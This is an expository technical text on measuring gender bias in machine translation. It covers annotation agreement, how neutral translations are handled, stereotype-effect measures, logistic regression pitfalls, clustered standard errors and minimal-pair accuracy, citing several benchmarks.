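Here p_o is the share of labels on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa reached 0.85 for DeepL's Greek translations, averaged 0.69 for Spanish, and was between 0.09 and 0.18 for Dutch.

The Dutch figures are low because GPT-4o labelled most Dutch occupation nouns male, while the researchers had labelled them neutral. The researchers followed the main Dutch dictionary, which marks many such nouns as usable for any gender. By their labels, 60% to 75% of each system's Dutch translations were neutral, and Dutch was the only one of the four languages with mostly neutral translations. GPT-4o's labels would have shown a strong masculine default in Dutch.

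GPT-4o also rarely used the "error" label. The human annotators used it for wrong words and for contradictory grammar, as in the Spanish "El serio ama de llaves", which combines a masculine adjective with a feminine expression for "housekeeper". Agreement was lowest on EuroLLM's translations, which had the most errors. EuroLLM also had the lowest share of masculine translations into Greek, German and Spanish (66%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o), but Hackenbuchner and colleagues warn that this is partly because so many of its translations were unusable.

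### Annotation by hand

*ConGA* sets out rules for human annotators. In the English text, they tag each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, based on context. In the Italian translation, they tag only words that visibly mark gender. Adjectives such as "sensibili" (sensitive), which have the same form for both genders, get no tag even if the text is clearly about women. Masculine forms that could be read as generic still count as masculine.

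Each person also has a number, which makes it possible to follow them through both texts and find contradictions. In one English sentence, someone tells a listener of unknown gender, "you're still dry, you're just being nice". The translation by TowerLLM, a version of TowerInstruct, made "dry" feminine and "nice" masculine, although both describe the same listener.

A trained linguist tagged the translations of two systems. When the source left a person's gender ambiguous but the translation specified it, TowerLLM used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine). mBART, an older translation model, used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88% masculine).

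Careful tags can still produce a misleading score. In *ConGA*, when the English stated a gender and TowerLLM's Italian translation marked one, the two genders matched in 277 of 285 cases (97%). Yet the reported recall is only 48.6% for masculine and 35.4% for feminine, because its denominator includes every gendered English word, and Italian often drops pronouns. The numerators also appear to count people while the denominators count words.

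In *ConGA*, about half of the people in the English text had no matching tag in the Italian. Some may have had a neutral translation, and others may have disappeared with a dropped pronoun. *ConGA* groups both as "unmatched," so its counts cannot show how often a system used neutral wording.

### What labelling errors do to a result

Words that a program cannot classify can unbalance a list, just as unusable translations can, so researchers should report how many occur in each condition.

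Treating uncertain words as masculine also causes a problem, because it can inflate the masculine count. Suppose a system translates 100 adjectives with a masculine cue and produces 45 masculine, 25 feminine and 30 neutral forms. With a feminine cue, it produces 25 masculine, 45 feminine and again 30 neutral forms. A program that labels neutral forms masculine would report 75% and 55% masculine, so the system would seem to favour the masculine in both conditions, even though it produced more feminine than masculine forms with the feminine cue.

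The difference between the conditions is still 20 points, so here the error exaggerates the masculine default but not the stereotype effect. It would also distort the stereotype effect if neutral forms were more common in one condition than in the other.

### Why quality scores are no substitute

Automatic quality scores need no labels, but they barely change when a translation gets gender wrong, and they can be biased themselves. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) tested whether quality estimation metrics, which work without a human reference, give higher scores to one gender when the source leaves gender open.

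The test set starts with English texts that mention a person's occupation but not the person's gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into 11 languages in a masculine and a feminine version, which differ only in the occupation and the words that agree with it. It also translated the English into Turkish and Finnish, which mark little gender, as two more source languages. Each of the 33 language pairs has 8,771 texts. The masculine and feminine versions are equally correct, so an unbiased metric should give them equal or nearly equal scores.

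The researchers measured the absolute difference between the two scores and divided it by the metric's range R:

Δ = |M(s, t_masculine) − M(s, t_feminine)| / R × 100%

M is the metric's score for translation t of source text s. All ten metrics gave the two versions significantly different scores in every language pair they ran on. The average difference was 0.010 for COMETKiwi22, a widely used metric, or 4.1% of its range. For MetricX-25-QE, the average difference was 11.9% of its range.

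The percentages are hard to compare between metrics. UvA-MT's average difference was 104% of its range, which would be impossible if the range covered the scores of individual texts. The researchers may have taken the range from averages instead, which would make all the percentages too large.

Metrics gave higher scores to the masculine version for ships' engineers and plumbers, and to the feminine version for midwives and child care workers. The masculine version's advantage was much larger, averaging between 15% and 18% among the ten occupations where it was greatest, while the feminine version's largest advantage was 7%. Texts with more gendered words also tended to have larger score differences, though this correlation was weak for most metrics.

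Part of the masculine preference could come from how the researchers made the texts. Claude translated each text into one version, then edited that version to produce the other. If the masculine version usually came first, the feminine one may be slightly less fluent. A newer Claude model compared the versions in a tenth of the data and judged that they differed only in gender in 98% of the Portuguese pairs and 87% of the Icelandic ones, but a manual review found that most of the flagged pairs were fine. A general difference in fluency would not easily explain why the preference reversed for midwives.

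A developer who used such a metric to choose between two candidate translations would therefore get more masculine forms for engineers and more feminine forms for midwives, even if the translation system had no gender bias. *GAMBIT+* has no neutral versions, so it does not show how the metrics would score a translation that avoids gender.

### Five ways to avoid gender

Dawkins and colleagues found five kinds of neutral translation in the output of the 21 systems they studied. These are their examples:

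| Strategy | "Fit" in Spanish | "Nonsensical" in Czech | "Cautious" in Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for both genders | fuerte | absurdní | varkár |
| Neuter form | (none) | nesmyslné | varkárt |
| Noun phrase or other part of speech | en forma | nemám smysl | á varðbergi |
| English word copied | fit | nonsensical | cautious |
| Combined ending | musculos(o/a) | nesmysln(ý/á) | huglítil(l) |

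The dictionary method makes this breakdown possible. GeNTE, an English-to-Italian benchmark of real sentences (later extended to more languages as mGeNTE), uses a trained classifier to judge whether a translation is neutral. The classifier gives less detail than the dictionary method does about how a translation avoids gender.

Some neutral translations are poor. A system that leaves "cautious" in English in an Icelandic sentence has failed to translate it, but the word still counts as neutral. When the English stated a gender, 28% of the Icelandic translations from ONLINE-G, an anonymised commercial system, were neutral, and almost a third of these were English words. Neuter forms are also questionable for describing people. Aya23, an open language model, used them for 12% of the adjectives in texts that stated the person's gender, which may reflect weak Icelandic rather than inclusive wording.

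In Spanish, nearly all the neutral translations were ordinary adjectives with one form for both genders. A system can produce one of these, such as "fuerte" ("strong"), without taking gender into account, just because the word is common. Combined endings such as "o/a" are better evidence that a system has detected the ambiguity, but only four of the 21 systems used them. Most of these endings offer only a masculine and a feminine option. The exception was Dubformer, a proprietary system that sometimes used "@" instead of "o/a" in Spanish.

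### Do systems turn to neutral wording when gender is open?

A high neutral share does not show that a system responds to ambiguity. Dawkins and colleagues therefore compared determined and ambiguous inputs. If M and N are the shares of all translations that are masculine and neutral, then:

- default masculine response: ΔM = M_ambiguous − M_determined
- gender-neutral response: ΔN = N_ambiguous − N_determined

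The determined texts describe equal numbers of men and women, so a system that handled gender perfectly would produce equal numbers of masculine and feminine adjectives for them, not counting neutral ones. If it also used neutral wording whenever the text didn't specify gender, ΔN would be large and ΔM negative.

When the ambiguity came from "I" or "you", ΔN was within 3 points of zero for every system and language. The masculine share rose in 37 of the 46 system-language combinations, with the largest increase for Llama3-70B in Czech, from 45% to 77%. The feminine share rose in the other nine. For CUNI-MH, a Czech university system, it rose from 43% to 60%.

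When the ambiguity came from "they", the masculine share rose in 45 of the 46 combinations. Dawkins and colleagues identified a gender-neutral response in five:

| System and language | Neutral with "he" or "she" | Neutral with "they" | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Icelandic | 22% | 40% | Combined endings |
| Aya23, Icelandic | 30% | 38% | Neuter forms and other parts of speech |
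| CUNI-GA, Czech | 20% | 28% | Adjectives with one form |
| ONLINE-W, Czech | 19% | 27% | Adjectives with one form |
| Unbabel-Tower70B, Czech | 19% | 27% | Adjectives with one form |

Claude's response is convincing because its combined endings, such as "(ur)" after an adjective, rose by 22 points, and a system does not produce such endings by accident. Claude rarely used similar endings in Czech or Spanish, though it could.

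The other four are weaker evidence. The comparison uses 352 determined and 176 ambiguous sentences. If the adjectives in each group had been drawn separately, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a rise of 7 or 8 points is only about two standard errors. With 46 combinations, one or two rises of that size would be unsurprising by chance.

The Czech results are doubtful for another reason. The neutral share rose for 15 of the 18 Czech systems, by an average of 3 points across all 18. Many systems may have responded slightly to "they", but the same pattern would appear if the "they" sentences happened to include more adjectives that Czech translates with a single form. Comparing only the adjectives that appear in both groups would settle this.

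ΔM can also mislead, because it measures the change in the masculine share rather than the share itself. Dubformer's Icelandic translations were already 62% masculine when the texts described equal numbers of men and women, and 69% masculine with "I" or "you". Its ΔM was only 7 points because its translations so often failed to match the stated gender. Claude 3.5's Czech translations had a ΔM of 23 points, but 66% of their ambiguous adjectives were masculine, slightly less than Dubformer's share.

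### "Their" and requests for alternatives

*GENDEROUS* also tests singular "they", with 30 sentences such as "The assistant finished their work". Hackenbuchner and colleagues accepted masculine and feminine translations when the sentence had no pronoun, but counted them as incorrect when it had "their". Even with "their", the share of neutral translations stayed close to zero in Greek, German and Spanish.

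Adding "their" to the source sentence made the Dutch translations less neutral. Without it, most were neutral because the occupation nouns were gender-neutral. With it, the neutral share was 70% for GPT-4o, 17% for EuroLLM, 7% for DeepL and zero for Google Translate. The systems often used "zijn werk" (his work) or "haar werk" (her work), which added a gender that the noun had left open. A program that checks only the occupation noun, as WinoMT's does, would miss this. DeepL and Google Translate also sometimes translated "their" as plural and made a single firefighter plural too, mostly in German.

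Changing the prompt can change the result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the 30 basic sentences again and asked for every possible gender alternative, it produced between 2.4 and 3.8 translations per sentence on average, depending on the language. The German alternatives were 29% masculine, 29% feminine and 17% neutral or inclusive. Most of the rest were errors or translations that gave both genders. The Greek alternatives were 47% masculine, 50% feminine and only 2% neutral or inclusive. EuroLLM mostly failed at the task and sometimes answered in English.

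A list with one version for each gender is balanced by design, and someone still has to choose a translation from it, so the balance between masculine and feminine is not evidence that the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias. The neutral alternatives matter more, because GPT-4o produced hardly any in German or Spanish by default.

Dawkins and colleagues saw the same sequence in a few examples with Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT. When asked only to translate, the models used masculine forms. When told to consider gender, they gave a masculine and a feminine version. They used neutral wording only after a reminder that gender is not binary. Claude then used the neuter, while ChatGPT replaced "muscular" with "having muscles". Google Translate gave two versions in Spanish but only the masculine in Icelandic.

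### What a bias score loses without neutral wording

The 2024 analysis of the dialogue suite included only masculine and feminine translations. This restriction makes sense because Dawkins and colleagues wanted to know what influences whether a system picks the masculine or the feminine when it uses a gendered form. But the resulting score cannot show whether a system avoided gendered forms.

Leaving out neutral translations can hide a lot, as Claude's Icelandic results show. When "they" replaced "he" or "she", the masculine share of all its translations rose from 42% to 51%. Among gendered translations alone, it rose from 54% to 85%. The second comparison suggests that Claude strongly defaults to men, but it omits the 40% of adjectives for which Claude avoided choosing a gender. The full figures are not entirely favorable either, since the feminine share fell from 36% to 9%. A labelling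 program that counted neutral forms as masculine would have been even more misleading, showing a rise from 64% to 91%.

Stereotyped adverbs hardly change the share of neutral translations, as ONLINE-W's Spanish translations showed. In GPT-4's Icelandic translations, the masculine share fell from 47% with masculine adverbs to 24% with feminine ones, but the neutral share only went from 21% to 22%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that systems select an adjective first and then its gender. This fits the finding that most neutral translations are ordinary adjectives with a single form. The conclusion may not hold in every case, since Claude's neutral share in Icelandic was 25% with masculine adverbs and 31% with feminine ones.

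Even when the share of neutral translations is the same with either adverb, it affects the size of the stereotype effect. ONLINE-W's Spanish translations went from 51% masculine with a masculine adverb to 28% with a feminine one, a drop of 23 points, the same as GPT-4's in Icelandic. Leaving out neutral translations raises the drop to 37 points for ONLINE-W and 29 for GPT-4. ONLINE-W looks more biased on this measure mainly because 36% of its translations were neutral, which leaves fewer gendered ones to divide by. The drop across all translations shows how often a reader would see a different gender, while the drop among gendered translations shows how strongly the adverb affects which gender appears.

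Accuracy on determined cases has a similar problem. A system that gets all of 60 easy cases right and half of 40 hard ones has an accuracy of 80%. A second system does equally well on the easy cases but uses neutral wording for all the hard ones. Its accuracy is 100% if neutral translations are excluded and 60% if they count as errors. The second system misgenders nobody, but it drops a gender that the source stated in 40 cases, and whether that is a fault depends on what the translation is for.

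## How is a stereotype effect calculated, and when does the number mislead?

Once every translated adjective has a gender label, a researcher can calculate a stereotype effect as the difference between two percentages. The dialogue suite has one measure for ambiguous cases and another for determined cases, and both leave out neutral translations.

### The two basic measures

For ambiguous cases, the effect is the masculine share under a masculine cue minus the masculine share under a feminine cue:

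effect (ambiguous) = M(masculine cue) − M(feminine cue)

In the Czech sentences with adverbs, the system CUNI-MH used masculine forms 62.1% of the time after masculine adverbs such as "suavely" and 5.0% of the time after feminine ones such as "gently". The stereotype effect is the difference between these two rates, so a system that ignored the adverb would score zero. CUNI-MH's effect of 57.1 points was the largest adverb effect that Dawkins and colleagues found in 2024.

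For determined cases, the effect is a difference in accuracy:

effect (determined) = accuracy(pro-stereotypical) − accuracy(anti-stereotypical)

GPT-4's Spanish adjectives had the right gender in 99.0% of pro-stereotypical cases and 52.8% of anti-stereotypical ones, so the effect is about 46 points.

The two formulas measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a system uses feminine forms for 95% of women with a female-stereotyped description and 75% of women with a male-stereotyped one. For men, the figures are 15% and 5%. The female stereotype raises the share of feminine forms by 20 points for women and 10 for men, an average of 15 points. Accuracy is 95% in pro-stereotypical cases and 80% in anti-stereotypical ones, also a difference of 15 points.

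Because this measure averages men and women, the same number can result from different errors. GPT-4's figures would fit a system that uses the feminine only when the pronoun and the stereotype both suggest a woman. Such a system gets male nurses right and female doctors wrong, so its anti-stereotypical accuracy is 50%. The figures would also fit a system that gets half of each group wrong. ONLINE-W's anti-stereotypical accuracy of 41.4% in Spanish rules out the first explanation for that system. Even if it got every woman wrong, it must also have used the feminine for at least 17% of the men, assuming that men and women count equally.

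A masculine default shrinks both measures. For this reason, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* also reports the ratio of masculine to feminine translations. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio far from 1 suggests that the stereotype gap means little.

### How a strong default hides an effect

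GPT-4's adverb results show how much this can matter:

| Target language | Masculine, no adverb | Masculine adverb | Feminine adverb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.9% | 100% | 97.7% | 2 points |
| Icelandic | 51.5% | 63.9% | 28.6% | 35 points |

Although the English sentences are the same, this result does not show that GPT-4 has weaker stereotypes in Spanish. The masculine share was already 98.9%, so a masculine adverb could add at most 1.1 points. A feminine adverb could change the share more, but only by overcoming a strong masculine preference in almost every sentence. Statisticians call this a floor effect, because the feminine share is already close to zero.

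The scenes with stereotyped characters support this explanation. GPT-4's Spanish translations of those scenes had an effect of 27 points in ambiguous cases, so the system associates gender with some descriptions. The adverbs alone may have been too weak a cue to show it.

A feminine default can hide an effect in the same way. ONLINE-A made 97.6% of its Czech adjectives feminine when the sentence had no adverb, and its adverb effect was 1.6 points.

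Floor effects also complicate comparisons between systems. Dawkins and colleagues observe that the systems most affected by adverbs include some without the usual masculine default, and describe the feminine default as unstable. It may be unstable, but a system that starts at 59% feminine, like ONLINE-W in Czech, also has room to move far in either direction. Part of the pattern would therefore appear even if every system responded equally strongly to the adverbs.

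### How logistic regression works

Logistic regression reduces this problem by using a scale on which small changes near 0% or 100% count for more. It starts from the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 75% of adjectives are feminine, the odds of a feminine adjective are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and −1.1 at 25%.

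The regression predicts the log-odds by adding up the contributions of several properties:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a feminine form, and each x is 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is not. Each coefficient β is the amount its property adds to the log-odds. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds when every x is 0. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed translations most likely.

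Dawkins and colleagues ran this regression on Claude 3.5's Spanish translations of the ambiguous scenes with stereotyped characters. The intercept was −6.83. A female-stereotyped character added 6.59, an adjective with a female stereotype added 0.85, and a negative adjective subtracted 0.56. To turn a total z back into a probability, a researcher calculates p = 1 / (1 + e^−z):

| Character and adjective | Calculation | Log-odds | Predicted feminine |
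|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped character, positive adjective | −6.83 | −6.83 | 0.1% |
| Female-stereotyped character, positive adjective | −6.83 + 6.59 | −0.24 | 44% |
| Female-stereotyped character, negative adjective | −6.83 + 6.59 − 0.56 | −0.80 | 31% |
| Male-stereotyped character, positive adjective with a female stereotype | −6.83 + 0.85 | −5.98 | 0.3% |
| Female-stereotyped character, positive adjective with a female stereotype | −6.83 + 6.59 + 0.85 | 0.61 | 65% |

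The adjectives in the table all describe character, and those in the first three rows have no gender stereotype. An adjective's female stereotype always adds 0.85 to the log-odds, but this raises the probability by 21 percentage points for a "pretty nurse" and by less than 0.2 points for a "tough engineer".

### When one condition has almost no feminine forms

Claude 3.5 almost never used a feminine adjective for a male-stereotyped character in Spanish, so the coefficient of 6.59 rests on very little data. Its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.0, judging by the published p-value. For a comparison of two conditions, the standard error of the coefficient is:

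SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of feminine and masculine forms under the feminine cue, and c and d are the same counts under the masculine cue. If the other three counts are large, a standard error of 1.0 means that c is about 1. Claude therefore seems to have produced only about one feminine adjective across all the male-stereotyped characters, though this is an estimate because the regression includes other variables. The effect is clearly large, but the data can't establish its size. The 95% range for the coefficient is about 4.6 to 8.6, so a female-stereotyped character could multiply the odds of a feminine form by anything from 100 to 5,200.

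If that one adjective had been masculine, the regression would have had no finite estimate. In the same notation, the coefficient is log(ad / bc), which requires dividing by zero when c is zero. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) explains that this is the simplest case of a problem called separation, in which a property predicts an outcome without exception. Some software gives no warning and prints a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error.

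This happened in some of the dialogue suite's regressions. For CUNI-GA's Czech translations of the conversations without stereotypes, the coefficient for a male referent is −27.04, with a p-value of 0.92. These values probably arose because the stated gender predicted some translations perfectly. The other coefficients suggest that the adjective was always feminine when a woman described herself. It would therefore probably be a mistake to conclude from the p-value that the stated gender made no significant difference.

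A common remedy is Firth's correction, which always gives a finite coefficient. For a two-by-two table, it means adding 0.5 to each count. If a system makes 0 of 130 adjectives feminine with a masculine cue and 3 of 130 with a feminine cue, the ordinary coefficient is undefined, but the corrected one is 1.97. A single adjective can still change the result substantially. If the system had made one adjective feminine with the masculine cue, the corrected coefficient would be 0.86, less than half as large.

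A researcher could also collect more data until an exception turns up. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, this required almost 12 times as much data on average in some scenarios. Firth's correction was more efficient in 68 of 72 scenarios, though it underestimated strong effects in some of the smallest samples. Extra sentences are easy to generate in a test suite, but they help much less if they reuse the same words.

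### Why coefficients do not compare simply across systems

Claude 3.5 and CommandR-plus have almost the same effect in the Spanish scenes with ambiguous characters, 39.1 and 39.0 points. Yet the coefficient for a female-stereotyped character is 6.59 for Claude and 3.56 for CommandR-plus, which multiplies the odds of a feminine translation by about 730 and 35. Most of this difference comes from the male-stereotyped characters, whose predicted feminine share is 0.1% with Claude and 2.0% with CommandR-plus, a gap few readers would notice in the translations.

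The choice of scale can even reverse a ranking, as it does for these three systems on the Czech adverb sentences:

| System | Feminine with masculine adverb | Feminine with feminine adverb | Effect in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH | 37.9% | 95.0% | 57 | 3.4 |
| ONLINE-W | 38.7% | 88.4% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.8% | 37.3% | 37 | 4.3 |

Claude has the smallest effect in points and the largest in log-odds. Points are better for measuring how often the adverb changes what a reader sees, and log-odds for measuring how strongly it works against the system's existing preference. But Claude's log-odds figure depends heavily on the 0.8%, which is equivalent to one adjective in 130.

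Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* that a logistic coefficient also depends on how much the outcome varies for reasons the regression leaves out, even if those reasons are unrelated to the cue. Suppose a cue adds 2 to the log-odds for every adjective. Without the cue, half of the adjectives have log-odds of −2 (12% feminine) and half have +2 (88%), an average of 50%. With the cue, the two halves rise to 50% and 98%, an average of 74%. A regression that does not distinguish the two kinds of adjective estimates the cue's coefficient from the change in the average, and the result is 1.05 instead of 2.

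Two systems could respond equally strongly to a cue but have different coefficients because one varies more from adjective to adjective. A sensible report gives the predicted percentages and the baseline alongside the coefficient, so readers can see where on the scale each system starts.

Percentages and regression can also disagree about a single system. CUNI-MH's feminine share in Czech rose from 70% with no adverb to 95% with a feminine one, but the regression gives the feminine adverb a coefficient of 0.05, which is practically no effect. Unlike the percentages, the regression includes adjectives with a gender stereotype, and the baseline has only a third as many sentences as each kind of adverb. The two analyses give nearly the same difference between masculine and feminine adverbs (3.4 and 3.3 in log-odds), so the evidence that the two kinds of adverb have different effects is much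 stronger than the evidence about which of them changed the translation.

### Why 390 sentences can be worth about 50

The adverb family has 390 sentences with a feminine adverb, but only three feminine adverbs. If half of the translations are feminine, the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 390) = 2.5 points

This formula assumes that the sentences are independent. They are not, because an adverb with an unusually strong effect influences all 130 sentences that contain it. Sentences that share a word in this way form a cluster.

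*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much clustering matters:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average cluster size and ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Even if ρ is 0.05, clusters of 130 have a design effect of 7.45, so 390 sentences contain as much information as 52 independent ones. The standard error rises to 6.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between masculine and feminine adverbs rises from 3.6 points to 9.8. A 10-point effect that looked convincing would then be about the size of a typical chance error.

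The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and real tests vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of clustering on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one test, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another.

Miller used clustered standard errors, which estimate the similarity from the data:

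SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the results of two different sentences in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers all such pairs. If the sentences in a cluster tend to be above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

This method needs many clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, the false positive rate is 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. The dialogue suite's 44 characters are close to the minimum, but its six adverbs are far below it.

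With only six adverbs, the adverb family cannot reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided permutation test, however many adjectives it has. If the labels "masculine" and "feminine" made no difference, each of the 20 ways to divide the adverbs into two groups of three would be equally likely to produce the largest gap. Even if the real division has the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20, or 1 in 10 if the researcher would have accepted a gap in either direction.

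The adverb results are still useful if the claim concerns only these six adverbs. The 130 adjectives are then the relevant sample, and a researcher can calculate the difference for each adjective and average the differences. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove the variation between easy and hard items. The suite can therefore show reliably that these adverbs affect a system's translations, but it is much weaker evidence that masculine and feminine ways of speaking do so in general.

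### Models that allow for repeated words

A mixed model deals with repetition by giving each repeated word its own adjustment. For the adverb sentences, it could look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × cue + u(adjective) + v(adverb)

The terms u and v are random effects. The model lets each adjective and adverb shift the log-odds by its own amount, assumes these shifts average zero, and estimates how much they vary. If the shifts vary a lot across adverbs, the estimate of β₁ becomes less certain.

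In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) used a similar statistical model to test language models that fill in missing words. They treated their six templates and the words for personality and character traits as random effects, since other researchers might have chosen different ones. They also reported how much of the variation in the scores gender explained. This measure is useful because even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant with enough sentences. When they repeated an earlier study of 104 nouns, the bias was significant, but gender explained only about 6% of the variation.

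Shrestha and colleagues analysed numerical scores, whereas the gender of an adjective is a choice between two forms. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of when language models refuse requests, applies a mixed model to a similar yes-or-no outcome. The mixed model allows both the starting refusal rate and the effect of changing the request to differ between language models. A gender suite could similarly allow an adverb's effect to differ between adjectives, since "gently" may affect "pretty" more than "clever". With only three adverbs of each kind, a mixed model still can't estimate the variation between adverbs well.

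The dialogue suite's regressions have no terms for individual adverbs, characters or adjectives, so their p-values probably overstate the certainty. These p-values are often tiny, such as 10⁻⁹³ for the effect of the characters on CUNI-MH's Czech translations. The largest effects would very likely remain significant under a stricter analysis. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological bias in language models, had a similar structure, pairing each of 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 invented biographies. When the researchers clustered the results by both question and biography, the large effects remained significant, but several small ones did not.

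A floor effect also distorts error estimates. Claude 3.5 used the masculine for 100% of its gendered Spanish adjectives after masculine adverbs, and the ordinary formula then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width at the extremes. For 0 feminine forms out of 130, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.9%. In their simulations, clustered standard errors were also unreliable on small samples. When both problems occur, researchers can use methods such as those in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, which apply corrections like Firth's to clustered yes-or-no data.

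### Testing many systems at once

The 2024 results include adverb effects for 50 combinations of system and language. If none of the systems responded to adverbs, a test with a 5% threshold would still produce two or three false positives on average. Dawkins and colleagues also ran their adverb regressions only on the three most affected systems in each language. This is a reasonable way to study strong effects, but some of the selected systems probably showed large effects partly by luck.

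*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections for multiple testing and applies them to every comparison, not just those the researcher wants to report. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of 50 p-values with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the second with 2 × 0.05/50, the third with 3 × 0.05/50 and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

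Suppose that the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant, because the second is above its threshold of 0.00102. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the first two are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of many systems, while Holm's method is better for claiming that a particular system is biased. Neither method corrects p-values that are too small because the analysis ignored clustering.

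### Does the translation change when the cue changes?

An average can stay almost the same while many individual translations change. Suppose that replacing "suavely" with "gently" turns 15 of 130 adjectives from masculine to feminine and 12 from feminine to masculine. The effect is 3/130, or 2.3 points, although 27 translations changed. *PowerBench* has a measure that would detect this:

direction = (b − c) / (b + c)

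Here b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. In this example the result is 3/27, or 0.11, so the changes went almost equally both ways. GPT-4's adverb effect in Spanish was also 2.3 points, but GPT-4 never used a feminine form after a masculine adverb. When the adverb became feminine, any change between gendered forms must therefore have been towards the feminine, so the direction is 1 and the effect is rare but completely consistent.

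When only a stereotyped cue changes, an ideal system keeps the gender the same. When "he" becomes "she", the gender should change as well. Minimal pair accuracy, the strict score for he/she pairs from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, measures whether it does:

minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both translations correct / all pairs

In 2026, Manna and colleagues applied it to three English-to-Italian systems that show the effect of successive stages of training. Llama 2 is a general language model, TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on single-language and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training to follow translation instructions. All three have the same size and the same decoder-only design, in which a single network reads the English and continues with the Italian, as in most chatbots.

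| System | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy | Pairs correct, female-stereotyped jobs | Pairs correct, male-stereotyped jobs | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 19% | 7% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 19% | 6% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 37% | 36% | 75.2% |

The figures for the two kinds of job can be calculated from the published breakdown of correct pairs, because the test set has equal numbers of each. Further training on text made little difference, but instruction training roughly tripled pair accuracy, which improved most for jobs with a male stereotype.

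Ordinary accuracy shows what changed less clearly than pair accuracy does. TowerInstruct was much more accurate than Llama 2 on women (52.0%, compared with 23.3%) but less accurate on men (72.9%, compared with 80.8%). A system that used more feminine forms, whatever the pronoun, could produce the same pattern. Pair accuracy makes this explanation unlikely, because such a system would give both sentences in a pair the same gender and get one wrong.

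This argument assumes that the system does not choose at random. A system that ignored the pronoun and randomly picked the masculine 85% of the time, independently for each sentence, would get 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%, of pairs right, which is roughly what Llama 2 scored. Counting the reversed pairs (feminine for "he" and masculine for "she") would show whether Llama 2 was choosing this way, because random choices would produce as many reversed pairs as correct ones. TowerInstruct's 36.7% is above the 25% that random choice could reach with both genders equally likely, which is its maximum.

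Newer designs had no advantage here. The older mBART scored 38.5% and NLLB-200 scored 30.2%, though both are encoder-decoder models, which read the source with one part of the network and write the translation with another. The scoring program found no gender in 9.4% to 12.8% of the decoder-only models' translations, but Manna and colleagues report that their conclusions hold even if all of those translations are counted as correct.

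The researchers also examined the models' attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. For pairs that the model got right, they measured the weight on "she" as the model wrote the occupation. In one of the most responsive parts of the network, this weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The larger increase, from Llama 2 to TowerBase, came at the stage where pair accuracy did not improve. TowerBase may have learned to attend to the pronoun without using it to choose the gender, but attention weights only correlate with a model's choices and do not prove what caused them.

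### Looking at more than one possible translation

A translation system usually assigns some probability to both genders and then produces one translation. If the masculine has a probability of 60% without a cue and 52% after "gently", both translations may be masculine, and every measure so far would show no effect. Miller suggests scoring the probabilities themselves where they are available, which also removes the randomness of a single answer. Setting the system's randomness to zero is a poor substitute, because the system would then choose the masculine every time, even at a probability of 52%.

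Where the probabilities are hard to use directly, a researcher can sample many translations, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues did. When their sentence about the mechanic had "she", OPUS-MT used the feminine in 43 of 128 Spanish samples. With "they", it never did. A researcher who took only one translation per sentence would probably have seen the masculine both times and concluded that the pronoun had no influence. But "she" raised the feminine share from 0% to 34%, though not enough to make the feminine the usual choice. After treatment to reduce its bias, the system used the feminine in 55 samples with "she", an improvement that a single translation could also have missed.

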